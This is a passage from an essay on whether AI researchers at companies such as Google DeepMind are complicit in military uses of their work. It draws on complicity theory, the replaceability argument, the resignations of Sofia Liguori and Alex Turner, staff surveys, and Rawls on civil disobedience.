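Lepora and Goodin discuss an older case with the same structure. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, more than a million people fled to camps in neighbouring countries. Men who had organised the killing controlled many of the camps and took a share of the food and medicine for their own forces, so aid agencies could not feed the refugees without also feeding the killers. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew, while other agencies stayed because refugees would otherwise have died. Lepora and Goodin argue that an agency that stayed could be complicit and still have been right to stay, because other reasons could outweigh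 its contribution to a wrong.

An AI researcher can defend her work in the same way, by pointing to the patients and pupils who benefit from it. But the aid agencies could not separate the refugees from the militias, whereas a developer can often turn down one customer and keep the rest. The good uses are a strong reason to keep building the model but a weak reason to supply the air force, since the radiologist would have the model either way. They are a better defense for an individual researcher than for her company, because she may have no say over who the customers are. If she cannot keep her work out of the military version, her choice is closer to the one the aid agencies faced.

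*Gaza, rivolta a Google DeepMind*, published by L'Antidiplomatico, quotes an unnamed Google DeepMind employee who said managers had repeatedly told staff that the Israeli military used their work only for administration. The employee answered that even administrative use makes what the speaker called genocide cheaper, faster and more efficient. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since an army that saves money on paperwork can spend it on weapons, but it applies equally to saving money on boots. Such general support is a contribution, but a slight one compared with software that picks targets.

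### When the builder cannot learn the use

When a system is used in classified work, the employees who helped build it may never learn whether the use was good or bad. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that this is why the Google employees who signed the April 2026 letter wanted the company "to reject any classified workloads". Those who stayed after Google signed a deal for such work face the question of whether not knowing how the system is used excuses them from responsibility for it.

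Ignorance is a good excuse when a person had no reason to suspect anything. Google staff who did not know about Project Maven until the press reported it in 2018 were not at fault for having improved the company's image-recognition tools. Kutz's gun dealer could have looked up the record, so ignorance is a bad excuse in his case.

The engineer on a classified contract fits neither description, because she cannot check but knows beforehand that she will not be able to. She is more like a dealer whose customer will buy only on condition that nobody looks him up. If the dealer agrees, he cannot later plead ignorance, because he accepted the sale on those terms.

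Comparing an army to a gun buyer who forbids questions is unfair in one respect. The gun buyer probably has something to hide, but an army that published its targets would warn the people it meant to attack. Commanders, military lawyers and legislators with security clearance can also check what the engineer cannot see, and she may reasonably leave the judgement to them, as the public does when a court hears evidence in private. How reasonable this is depends on whether those people are doing their job and on how the army has behaved before. An engineer can find out a good deal about both from public sources, and she is responsible for her ignorance if she declines to look.

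An engineer's ignorance of how her model is used also limits what her critics can claim. The BBC and other outlets have reported staff fears about targeting, but as IBTimes UK notes, these reports do not establish that Google's models independently select targets on the battlefield. Critics cannot show that an engineer was complicit in a wrong unless they know that one occurred. They can say only that she risked complicity. Two engineers who sign up for identical classified projects take the same risk, even if one model ends up scheduling lorries and the other helps to kill civilians. Only the second engineer has contributed to a wrong. But each had to decide whether to refuse before anyone could know how her model would be used, so her ignorance does not settle whether she should have refused.

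### Sofia Liguori

Liguori's job at Google DeepMind was a real example of unrelated work. She had a background in theoretical physics and joined the London laboratory in May 2023. Her team looked for socially useful applications of AI, and her project used it to route electricity through power grids with less waste. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) quotes her as saying that she knew "nothing" at the time about Project Nimbus, the $1.2 billion Israeli contract that Google shares with Amazon.

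She learned of it in 2024, when Google dismissed American employees who protested it, according to HR NEWS, a newsletter on employment. She wore a Palestine hoodie to the office but did not know what else to do. While on maternity leave, she followed the war in Gaza every day and thought about not returning to work. Then a colleague who was leaving for ethical reasons put her in touch with staff trying to organise a union.

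Liguori returned in August 2025 and spent the next year organising. She wrote to her team asking how it could "do AI for good" without even talking about Nimbus. She says that a senior manager turned down her request to discuss the contract at a team meeting, and that when she posted links to news articles containing the word "genocide", the company deleted them under a rule against aggressive language. She helped organise a demonstration outside the office in February 2026 and signed the letter against classified work in April.

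The day after Google announced its agreement with the Pentagon, Sofia Liguori began what she called a "personal sick-out", combining sick leave and holiday to stop working, Biddle reports. She told Breese that the mental toll of staying had become too great. She resigned on 20 October with a letter to colleagues titled "Stay Human", a phrase she took from the Italian activist Vittorio Arrigoni, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026). About two weeks later, a Google executive told the company's British staff that it would not enforce the lifetime ban on criticism.

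She starts from the claim that Google is complicit in genocide because it supplies Israel's government and military. She says her team made the company look benevolent, and has called her work "building the nice face of the devil". In Democracy Now!'s *Meet AI Engineer Who Resigned from DeepMind* (2026), she said she could not "in good faith" promote AI as a benefit to humanity while ignoring what the company was doing. Her letter also claims more broadly that the race to deploy AI agents in today's society will be "a net evil". Good uses such as better power grids count against this broader claim, because it concerns the balance of good and harm, but they do not answer the charge about Gaza.

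Israel strongly rejects the accusation of genocide, which a United Nations commission of inquiry has also made. Știrile ProTV's *Val de demisii la Google din cauza contractelor militare pentru inteligența artificială* reports that an Israeli minister dismissed the claims in a recent documentary about AI targeting in Gaza as false and distorted. Google rejects the premise that its technology is being used to harm civilians, and has said that Nimbus is not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Responding to the resignations, a spokesperson said that Google reviews all its public-sector contracts through a consistent process covering its acceptable-use policies and AI principles, and that staff have safe channels for raising concerns.

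The public evidence about Nimbus supports part of her case. HR NEWS summarises the main documents. Under a draft contract that TIME magazine saw in 2024, Google would charge Israel's defence ministry more than $1 million to help it expand its access to Google Cloud. The draft was unsigned and did not say what the ministry would use the service for, and TIME found no evidence that it was used in targeting. An Israeli procurement document names two state-owned arms makers among the bodies that must normally use Google or Amazon for any cloud services they buy. These documents make it hard to believe that the contract has nothing to do with the military. But they do not show what the military did with the service, and Liguori herself says there is no exact list of the applications that involved Google's AI.

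Her own share would be small even if every claim about Google were true. On Kutz's account, she took part in a project about electricity, and on Lepora and Goodin's, she contributed some goodwill to a company that already had plenty. But she could have a reason to leave without being gravely complicit. When she speaks of complicity, she mostly means the company's. She says she herself felt hypocritical because her job was to present Google's AI as a force for good and she no longer believed it was, a conflict she could recognize without access to classified systems.

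### Every employee and every taxpayer

If someone who works on power grids can be complicit in a war, it is hard to see who cannot be. The cook in the company canteen feeds the engineers, subscribers provide revenue, and taxpayers fund the army. Critics of broad accounts of complicity say that a charge that applies to everyone doesn't help anyone decide what to do. They can add that a society could not function if bakers and electricity suppliers were responsible for whatever their customers did, and that holding suppliers responsible makes even less sense when the customer is an elected government accountable to voters and courts. On this view, most staff at an AI company may do their jobs with a clear conscience, because the army is responsible for its own conduct.

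Kutz's account has trouble with this objection. If the joint project is everything the company or the country does, the canteen cook and the taxpayer take part in it, and Kutz cannot excuse them on the ground that they made no difference. If the project is only the targeting work, they are not responsible, but perhaps the person who trained the model is not responsible either.

Lepora and Goodin can distinguish the taxpayer, the engineer and the cook by degree. The taxpayer pays under threat of prosecution, supplies a tiny fraction of the budget and may oppose the war. The engineer who adapts a model for targeting chose the job, could lawfully leave it and does something specific that the army needs. The cook is also free to leave, but his contribution is no greater than the taxpayer's. Someone could still object that the taxpayer bears some responsibility. Katz, who applies their account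 to shoppers, accepts a similar conclusion, that a single purchase can contribute causally to a company's wrongdoing even when it makes no difference to the outcome. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a slight share of responsibility calls for a slight response, such as voting or asking a manager a question.

The objection does succeed against anyone who refuses in order to avoid taking part in any wrong. An engineer who leaves a developer over its military contracts will still pay tax, and her next employer may well rent its computers from the same company.

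## Whether refusing changes anything

When an engineer refuses a task, her employer can often give it to someone else. Staff who dislike a project sometimes stay on it for that reason. Their reasoning, the replaceability argument, runs as follows:

1. If I refuse, someone with no more scruples than I have will do the work.
2. The outcome will be no better, and it may be worse.
3. I will lose the influence I would have had by staying.
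4. So I should stay.

The conclusion follows from these facts only if people should do whatever leads to the best outcome. An objector can reject that moral assumption or argue that the facts are different in her case.

### George the chemist

In *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), written with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, the British philosopher Bernard Williams questioned the moral assumption. His example is George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. In God and the Good Life's summary, *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, George is in poor health and cannot find work. His wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but the older chemist replies that the job will still exist if he refuses it. William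 MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) adds that whoever takes the job instead will pursue the research with far greater zeal.

A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, would say that George should obviously take the job, because his family would gain and the research would go more slowly. Williams doubted that this was right and denied that it was obvious. He objected that utilitarians leave out the idea that each person is "specially responsible for what he does", rather than for what other people do. He connected this idea with integrity, which means roughly that a person's actions express their own deepest commitments. If George must give up his opposition to chemical weapons whenever someone else's plans make that useful, it is hard to say in what sense that opposition was his commitment.

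In Williams's companion case, a captain's men are about to shoot twenty captives, and the captain offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim kills one. If Jim refuses, a man called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Williams denies that Jim's refusal would make Pedro shoot, because Pedro has intentions of his own. Similarly, a colleague who takes over a task that an engineer has refused is responsible for deciding to do it. But as MacAskill points out, Williams also supposed that the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should kill the captive, so he did not mean integrity to outweigh every other consideration.

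Critics say that such refusals only keep the refuser from being personally involved in wrongdoing. In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed a principle he named after the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who had said that lies might come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover objected that people who follow this principle when it doesn't help the victims seem to care more about their own virtue than about the victims. If a chemist turns down a job developing poison gas and a keener chemist perfects it, the refusal hasn't helped the people who breathe the gas.

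Williams had already considered a similar charge against Jim, that refusing to shoot would be "self-indulgent squeamishness". He replied that Jim could accept the charge only by treating his revulsion as merely an unpleasant feeling, which would weigh little against other people's lives. But Jim's revulsion expresses his belief that the killing would be wrong, and calling him squeamish doesn't show that the belief is false. George can give the same reply, and the charge has less force against him because his feelings are a larger part of what is at stake. The reply is a good answer to the charge of squeamishness but a weaker one to Glover, whose complaint is about the victims, not the refuser's feelings.

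Whether refusing is justified therefore depends partly on how much others lose by it. If someone else would do exactly the same work, refusing makes nobody worse off, and even a modest concern for integrity can justify it. Glover's criticism applies only when refusing makes things worse, either because the replacement is more dangerous or because the objector could have done some good by staying. So most of the case for staying at an AI company depends on whether the objector could influence what it does.

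Glover did not excuse people whose contribution to a harm is too small to notice. He imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could detect what any single bandit took, but all the villagers go hungry. An engineer likewise cannot defend improvements to a targeting system on the ground that each one is trivial.

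### The difference a job makes

MacAskill thinks people should judge a job by the difference they would make in it. His example is Sophie, who could work for a charity that saves lives in poor countries. If she would save ten lives a week and the next-best candidate would save nine, her taking the job saves one life a week. Likewise, if Sophie works for a petrochemical company, she is responsible for making things worse only if she causes more pollution than her replacement would have. Since she cares about the climate, she might cause less.

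MacAskill concludes that it is often better to take a lucrative, morally controversial job and give much of the salary to charity than to earn less in a blameless one. He limits this to jobs in which a person does no more harm than a replacement would, or does harm only as a side effect of a much greater good, and he excludes "reprehensible" careers, such as that of a hit man. He accepts that George may have a reason of integrity to refuse, but thinks that many people lack the kind of commitment that would give them such a reason, or misunderstand the commitment they have. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to pay for Karl Marx's research, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

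His other historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. George, too, would be a better choice than his rival only because he would be less productive at making weapons. An AI company hires a researcher because it expects her to be better than the other candidates. If the company is right and the project is harmful, she will add to the harm. She could copy Schindler only by secretly underperforming, which carries risks for users.

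MacAskill's paper concerns people who take jobs to earn money for charity, which few objectors at AI companies plan to do. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation he co-founded, apologised for having sometimes presented the argument too simply, including as a partial defence of harmful jobs. The argument shows that a worker's real effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and someone responsible for half of a great harm has still done great harm. The post also points out that most moral theories other than utilitarianism forbid harming someone who would have been harmed anyway, such as shooting a man whom a hit man is about to shoot.

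### Would someone else do the work?

Employers cannot always replace an objector. 80,000 Hours observes that a skilled post may stay empty at the salary on offer, and that the next candidate may be much worse. Hiring a substitute also creates a vacancy elsewhere. Todd (2012) calls this the "iteration effect" in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* Suppose Ana turns down a job on a military project and Ben leaves a medical-imaging firm to take it. The firm then hires Carla from a bank. Ana's refusal has left the bank without an engineer and the military project much as it was. If the medical firm cannot replace Ben, patients are worse off. A rich AI company can outbid most other employers, so it is less likely to be left short of staff.

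Interviews with software engineers show that refusing work sometimes changes the outcome, but not always. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) draws on 115 survey responses and 21 interviews, held in 2022, with people who had developed ethical concerns about software they were asked to work on. One developer turned down a contract and the company hired someone else. He later thought it would have been more ethical to accept the work and do it badly. Another resigned from a project where nobody else had serious programming skills, and assumed it had collapsed without him. A third heard that the client had cancelled the project after he left. An engineer on hospital software refused to put patients at risk with a rushed update and told his manager to fire him if necessary. Managers then reconsidered the update.

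People also had some success by staying. One machine-learning researcher, worried about software that identifies strangers from their faces, persuaded his managers to build a tool that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. He argued that the team was too small for the original plan and played down his ethical reasons. The study's participants were volunteers, so it cannot show how common these outcomes are.

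The first premise of the argument is more plausible when applied to a whole company. Dennis, reporting for Military.com, lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceX/xAI among the firms cleared for the Pentagon's classified networks, so the military will have capable models whichever of them refuses. Cameron Chell, who runs a drone manufacturer, applied the same argument to countries. He told Dennis that it would be irresponsible for the United States to hold back while its adversaries advance, and that there was "no stopping it".

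Chell may well be right that armies will go on using AI, but that does not mean suppliers must accept every use. Anthropic, for example, was willing to supply the Pentagon and refused only two uses. Whether a company agrees to sell may also depend on what its rivals do. If Google had refused early, OpenAI and Anthropic might have found it easier to insist on the same limits. Nobody can now test that, and xAI would probably have supplied the Pentagon anyway.

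### Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind

In the months before he resigned from Google DeepMind in June 2026, the safety researcher Alex Turner tried to use what influence he had. Much of what the public knows about his campaign comes from him. He does not quote private conversations without permission, and he warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions of them.

Turner began his effort in January, after federal officers shot dead at least two people, including Alex Pretti. He learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies of the Department of Homeland Security, and wanted the company to stop. Google says immigration agents use only commercially available services. In February, as the Pentagon put pressure on Anthropic, Turner shifted his attention to the military agreement Google was negotiating.

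He expected Google to ignore a petition, and thought it could withstand losing a hundred ordinary engineers but not a few people it could not replace, or perhaps even one. He chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who helps lead Gemini. In 2018 Dean had signed a public pledge not to participate in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

On 26 February Turner urged colleagues in an internal discussion channel to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 responded with a heart, and he wrote to them privately. Within a day or two, about 250 staff had signed a letter asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop a deal that crossed the two limits.

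Turner also looked for help outside Google. At a conference in Paris, he approached Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long campaigned against autonomous weapons. Russell criticised the Pentagon's conduct from the stage and said his organisation, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, would try to poll its members if there was time. Turner says no poll or statement followed. One explanation he received was that Anthropic had already announced it would not give way.

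In March a non-profit group, Protect Democracy, organised a court brief in which AI professionals supported Anthropic's lawsuit. Turner says he was responsible for eight of the 18 signatures from Google DeepMind, and he also asked Dean, who signed. On 18 March The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. They remembered that staff protests had ended Google's part in Project Maven, and the brief had added to their worry that the company might back out again. Turner attributes some of this reluctance to his work on the brief. If the report is accurate, his claim is fair, and it shows that staff dissent may influence a customer even when the company ignores it.

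Turner thought Dean would need something specific to ask for if he threatened to leave, so Turner took holiday to write a 25-page proposal. It would bar Google's AI from selecting and attacking targets without appropriate human control over each engagement, and from turning bulk data into profiles of people who were not already under investigation. A board of seven senior staff, appointed by the chief scientist, would advise on contracts. Executives could overrule the board, but all AI staff would learn of it from a yearly report. According to Turner, an expert on the use of AI in warfare called the proposal "actually pretty good".

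Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean head the board, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to members of their teams, who liked the proposal but said he would not hear back for months. He pressed for a quicker decision and got no answer. Turner acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate complication he did not know about.

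Google signed the contract on 27 April, and Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11.45 that night. The contract, as reported, contained no binding terms like those he had proposed. He left without another job and turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

Turner believes Dean could have stopped the deal. He guesses that Dean never threatened to leave, because he thinks a threat would have put at least one binding limit in the contract. Turner is inferring this from the result. Dean may have pressed hard in private and lost, and the Pentagon, which wanted "any lawful use" terms from every supplier, might have rejected any limit he won.

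### The case for staying

Hassabis has given the fullest defence of staying. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, he tried to put the laboratory under a partly independent board, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused. In *The Infinity Machine*, a book about him, Hassabis explains that the experience led him to think a board probably would not do the right thing in a crisis, and to doubt that anyone could write good rules years in advance. He thought it was better to earn the trust of Google's leaders, because "you are now at the table" when a safety question arises and can help decide it.

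He has also defended the military work itself, arguing that the world has become more dangerous and that nobody can take the survival of democratic values for granted. He thinks Google should weigh each use and go ahead only if the benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

An employee who accepts this could add that if everyone with scruples resigns, the next contract goes to a team in which nobody objects. People who stay can also stop projects that outsiders never hear about. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg News saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Such a review can stop a project only if someone inside the company is willing to object.

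Turner asks what Hassabis has achieved by staying involved in Google's decisions. Hassabis was involved throughout the negotiations, but judging by the reported wording, Google made no binding concession to staff with ethical objections. Turner also thinks a trusted individual is a poor substitute for a board, because the individual is under the same pressure, owns shares in the company, is friends with colleagues and does not have to tell anyone what happened. Hassabis also signed the 2018 weapons pledge, and Turner argues that people who sign such a pledge and then stay teach others to ignore their next promise. A signatory could answer that supplying a general model without a firm ban on autonomous weapons is not the same as supporting such weapons. Turner replies that the military wants them and Google has given up the means of preventing their use.

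Turner concedes that Hassabis may have averted something worse. This kind of influence is hard to judge from outside, because a bad clause that someone kept out of a contract leaves no trace. People who stay can therefore easily overestimate their influence, and people who leave can easily underestimate it. An employee who stays can guard against overestimating hers by deciding beforehand what she expects to achieve and by when. The drone contest suggests that objections inside Google sometimes succeed, but the classified agreement suggests that they failed when the government was pressing hardest.

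Hassabis's defence also applies better to him than to most of his staff. A chief executive hears about a contract before the company signs it, but Turner could not get a decision on his proposal and Liguori could not get her team to discuss Project Nimbus. Employees like them may lose little influence by resigning. Staying does let them campaign from inside for a time, as Turner did. If he had resigned in January, he could not have posted in the internal channel or taken his proposal to Dean over lunch.

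### What staff say they would do

Surveys suggest that many AI researchers are willing, at least in principle, to refuse military work. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey, conducted in September and October 2019, of researchers who had papers accepted at two leading conferences. Of the 3,030 researchers emailed, 524 completed at least part of the survey, which asked whether they supported or opposed other researchers working on particular military uses of AI. About 58 per cent strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 per cent for surveillance tools and 6 per cent for logistics.

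The survey then asked opponents what they would do if their own organisation decided to do such work. Among those who opposed autonomous weapons, 75 per cent said they would avoid working on them and 42 per cent said they would resign or threaten to. Those who would resign or threaten to made up 31 per cent of all respondents, and those who would speak out in the media or online made up 25 per cent. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2020 study of AI professionals in the United States by Aiken, Kagan and Page also found more opposition to battlefield uses than to other work.

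These answers probably overstate how many people would leave. Threatening to resign is much easier than resigning, and the survey counted the two together. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, where the question was less likely to arise. Google's 2026 agreement was also a less clear-cut case, since it covered general-purpose models and staff could reasonably disagree about whether it amounted to work on weapons. Still, when Turner published his account that summer, he knew of only one other person who had left over the agreement, the security director René Mayrhofer.

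Belfield cites a smaller 2019 survey of British technology workers by the research group Doteveryone, in which 16 per cent of those working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. This suggests that AI staff were unusually ready to leave, but it does not show how serious the feared harms were or whether leaving changed anything.

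The engineers Widder and colleagues interviewed explain some of the gap between opinions and action. Several said debts or dependants made it harder to refuse, while others could afford to because they had savings or help from their parents. One interviewee pointed out that Indian engineers on American work visas may have to leave the country if they lose their job and do not quickly find another. Surveys that cover only convictions will miss these differences.

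### Scarce specialists and joint refusals

In 2019 Hassabis advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet". In an interview that Belfield quotes, he said there were not enough researchers to go around, so each had a lot of power. Belfield expects this power to weaken if universities train new specialists faster than demand grows, or if companies move from research to more routine development, which needs less skill.

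Signing a letter gives a company much less reason to act than resigning does, because the person who signs goes on working. If the head of a major research programme left, the company might lose months of progress to its rivals. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5 per cent of its staff, signed a letter asking it to end its military contracts. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* reported that Google had taken no decisive action. The larger letter of April 2026 did not stop the classified agreement either.

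Large groups can still have an effect. Google decided not to renew Project Maven after a large staff petition. Petitions are most useful when they make executives believe that employees will leave. But Turner thought a large group was easy to break up. A company could offer the group's most valuable members a retention bonus of, for example, $15 million. Once a few accepted, the rest would doubt one another and stay.

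In a model published in 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will join in. The threshold is not a measure of how serious a wrong must be before someone objects. Suppose five engineers receive the same assignment and can all see who has refused.

| Engineer | Others who must refuse first: team A | Others who must refuse first: team B |
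|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 |
| Chloe | 2 | 2 |
| Dev | 3 | 3 |
| Ewa | 4 | 4 |

In team A, Ana refuses on her own. Ben will refuse if one other person does, so he joins her. Chloe needs two others, so she refuses next, and Dev and Ewa follow until all five have refused. In team B, Ben needs two others, as Chloe does, so nobody follows Ana, and the manager gives her share of the work to the other four. The only difference between the teams is that Ben needs one more person in team B, but a manager would conclude that everyone in team A objects to the work and that team B has a single troublemaker.

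Ben and Chloe can change the result in team B if each promises to refuse if the other does. Ben then has Ana and Chloe with him, and Chloe has Ana and Ben, which is enough for both to refuse. Dev sees three refusals and joins, and Ewa follows. Nobody's opinion of the assignment has changed. Petitions with conditional pledges use the same method, for example when staff promise to stop work only if fifty colleagues promise too.

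People have good reasons not to want to refuse alone. A manager can dismiss one engineer more easily than five, and a colleague's refusal may reveal something about the project that others had missed. Joint refusals also undermine the replaceability argument. In a team of five, each engineer can truthfully say that the other four could do the work without her. If they all reason this way, the work goes ahead because each assumes the others will do it. But the company may not be able to find five outsiders with the same skills if they refuse together.

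Turner's plan depended on a similar promise. Several senior employees had told him that they would take a firm stand with Pichai if Dean did. In Granovetter's terms, each had a threshold of one, so the plan needed someone with a threshold of zero to act first. As far as anyone outside Google knows, nobody did before the company signed.

More people left later in the year. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who had argued in an essay that trust in leaders cannot replace formal oversight, resigned from Google DeepMind in October, the same month as Liguori. He said Google's governance was inadequate for deploying AI in military and classified settings, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. The earlier departures may have made it easier for both of them to resign, but the contracts and the war in Gaza gave them independent reasons to do so.

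## Rawls on refusal in a nearly just society

A person who thinks a law is unjust may still have a duty to obey it, even when disobeying would do some good. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) tries to work out where that duty ends. The book first appeared in 1971, when the United States was still conscripting men to fight in Vietnam, and in one chapter Rawls discusses people who break the law in protest and people who refuse to serve in a war.

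Rawls's theory covers only what he calls a nearly just society, a democracy that is mostly well ordered but in which some serious injustices occur. Its citizens broadly agree about what justice requires and accept the constitution as legitimate. Rawls asks what these citizens should do when their duty to respect the law conflicts with their duty to oppose injustice. He leaves out corrupt and tyrannical systems because he sees no such puzzle there. If any means of overturning such a system is justified, he argues, nonviolent opposition is.

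### The two principles of justice

Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it, such as whether they were rich or poor. He argues that people in this imagined situation, which he calls the original position, would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, including the vote, free speech and freedom of conscience. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance of reaching the better positions (fair equality of opportunity) and the inequalities benefit the worst-off (the difference principle). The first principle has priority, so a government may not take away poor people's votes in return for higher wages.

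These principles describe a society in which everyone complies with them, so Rawls needs a further argument about how people in a nearly just society should respond to those who do not.

### Why some unjust laws bind

Rawls holds that the injustice of a law is not usually enough reason to disobey it, just as its legal validity is not enough reason to obey it. His argument starts from the natural duty of justice, which requires everyone to support just institutions, whether or not they have agreed to do so. These institutions include a just constitution, and a democratic constitution has to settle disagreements by some form of majority vote. But majorities make mistakes, because they lack knowledge or favour their own interests, and no voting procedure can guarantee just laws. Someone who supports the constitution must therefore put up with some unjust laws.

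Rawls argues that free people would agree to a procedure whose results may go against them, because any workable procedure is better than no agreement. Nobody would accept a procedure that always favoured someone else. Even people with the best intentions disagree about justice, so they all accept the risk of suffering from one another's mistakes.

Suppose a parliament passes a tax that falls somewhat unfairly on tenants. The tenants lost this vote but may win the next, and on Rawls's account they should pay. He writes that citizens submit their conduct to the majority but not their judgement, so the tenants do not have to agree that the tax is fair.

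Rawls also considers a mathematical argument for trusting the majority's judgement, which originated with the eighteenth-century French thinker Condorcet. If each of 101 legislators has a 60 per cent chance of judging a law correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But legislators influence one another in debate, so their votes are not independent. The argument also depends on each legislator being more likely to be right than wrong, which would have to be shown. With a 40 per cent chance each, the majority would be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Rawls thinks discussion usually improves decisions because people pool what they know, but a vote is still fallible evidence of what is just.

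On some matters, such as how much one generation should save for the next, the principles of justice allow a range of answers. If a law falls within the range that reasonable legislators could support, Rawls treats the majority's decision as binding in practice, because opponents cannot show that it is unjust.

The duty to comply has limits:

- Over the long run, the burden of injustice should fall more or less evenly on different groups.
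- The hardship should not be too heavy in any particular case.
- Nobody has to accept the denial of basic liberties, whether their own or other people's.

The tenants' tax is within these limits if it is modest and other groups also lose their fair share of votes. The duty to comply becomes doubtful for a minority that has suffered injustice for many years, since other groups are not bearing a similar share of it. Within these limits, people also have what Rawls calls a duty of civility. They should not treat every fault in their institutions as an excuse for disobeying, or exploit unavoidable loopholes in the rules. He thinks people would stop trusting one another if they did.

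### Three conditions for civil disobedience

Rawls does not think every illegal response is justified when a law exceeds the limits. He sets three conditions for civil disobedience, though he calls them presumptions and expects exceptions.

For Rawls, civil disobedience must target a substantial and clear injustice, because protesters are appealing to the majority's sense of justice. He would normally restrict it to serious breaches of equal liberty and blatant breaches of fair equality of opportunity. He prefers targets that stand in the way of correcting other injustices. Denying a minority the vote is one example, because people who cannot vote have little chance of changing any other law.

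The protesters must also have made normal appeals in good faith, without success. They do not have to exhaust every legal means, which would be impossible because they could always appeal again. It is enough that past attempts have shown the majority to be immovable or apathetic. In extreme cases they need not make normal appeals at all. Rawls says that if a legislature banned the religion of a weak minority, nobody could expect the minority to begin with ordinary politics, and even civil disobedience might be too mild.

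Finally, protesters may have to show restraint when many groups have equally good claims. Ten minorities might have suffered equally for equally long, and all have appealed in vain. The majority may listen if one of them occupies a public square, but if all ten do it in the same week, the public may lose track of what any of them wants, and the disorder may damage a constitution that all ten have a duty to support. Rawls dismisses a lottery among the groups as unrealistic and suggests that they form an alliance to limit the total amount of disobedience.

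Rawls admits that this situation is unlikely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that other groups may be unable or unwilling to coordinate, and argues that this should not make a protest unjustified. That is a good objection to requiring an actual agreement, but it doesn't refute Rawls's more modest point that a group should consider what would happen if everyone with an equally good claim did the same.

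A group that meets the conditions has a right to disobey, but Rawls thinks using that right may still be unwise, for example if protest would only provoke harsh retaliation. He also says some allowance must be made for harm to innocent third parties.

### Why liberty comes before economic injustice

Rawls prefers protests about liberty partly because violations of liberty are easier to establish. When a state bars a minority from voting, holding office or owning property, the injustice is visible in its institutions. The difference principle is much harder to apply. Judging whether an economic policy benefits the worst-off as much as it should requires economic theory, a wealth of statistics, and what he calls "shrewd judgment and plain hunch", so reasonable people reach different conclusions.

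Self-interest also complicates protests against economic policy. Someone protesting against a tax may sincerely believe that it harms the poor, but it may also cost her money, so she may find it hard to be sure of her own motives and harder to convince anyone else of them. Rawls therefore leaves most economic disputes to ordinary politics, unless a tax is clearly designed to attack a basic liberty. He expects that if the equal liberties are secure, other injustices may last but will not get out of hand.

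Critics think Rawls rules out too much by requiring protesters to appeal to principles of justice that the majority already shares. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some object that this excludes appeals to other moral principles, such as those about the treatment of animals. Others point out that movements such as abolitionism tried to change what most people thought was just. Under Rawls's requirement, the worst injustices might be the hardest to protest against, because the majority would not see them as injustices.

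Rawls's partial answer is to distinguish a society that violates its own standards from one whose standards are unjust. An appeal to shared principles makes sense in the first case. In the second, as when the accepted principles serve a narrow class, he says people may have no choice but to oppose the principles and the institutions that rest on them. But he then has to say that a society with badly mistaken standards is not nearly just, so his theory offers less guidance about it. An economic injustice is also no less grave for being hard to prove. A policy that leaves thousands destitute may do more harm than a petty restriction on assembly, even if economists argue for years about its effects.

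### Who decides

The conditions leave open who judges whether a protest meets them. Rawls accepts that everyone must judge for themselves, despite the risk of anarchy, because people remain responsible for what they do and cannot pass the blame to a court or a legislature. But they have to apply the political principles behind the constitution to the facts, and leave aside their own interests and party loyalties.

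Strong feelings do not settle the matter either. When Rawls describes how ideal legislators would vote, he gives no extra weight to the most confident, because even among impartial people they seem no more likely to be right.

Rawls compares citizens to scientists, who often agree despite having no final authority over them because they assess evidence by shared standards. The comparison helps only up to a point, since scientists can usually wait for another experiment, whereas a citizen who has received a summons has to act by a certain date. Rawls concedes that he cannot rule out serious strife. If justified disobedience leads to it, he blames the people whose abuse of power made the disobedience justified. That answer helps only when the protesters are right about the injustice, which the two sides dispute.

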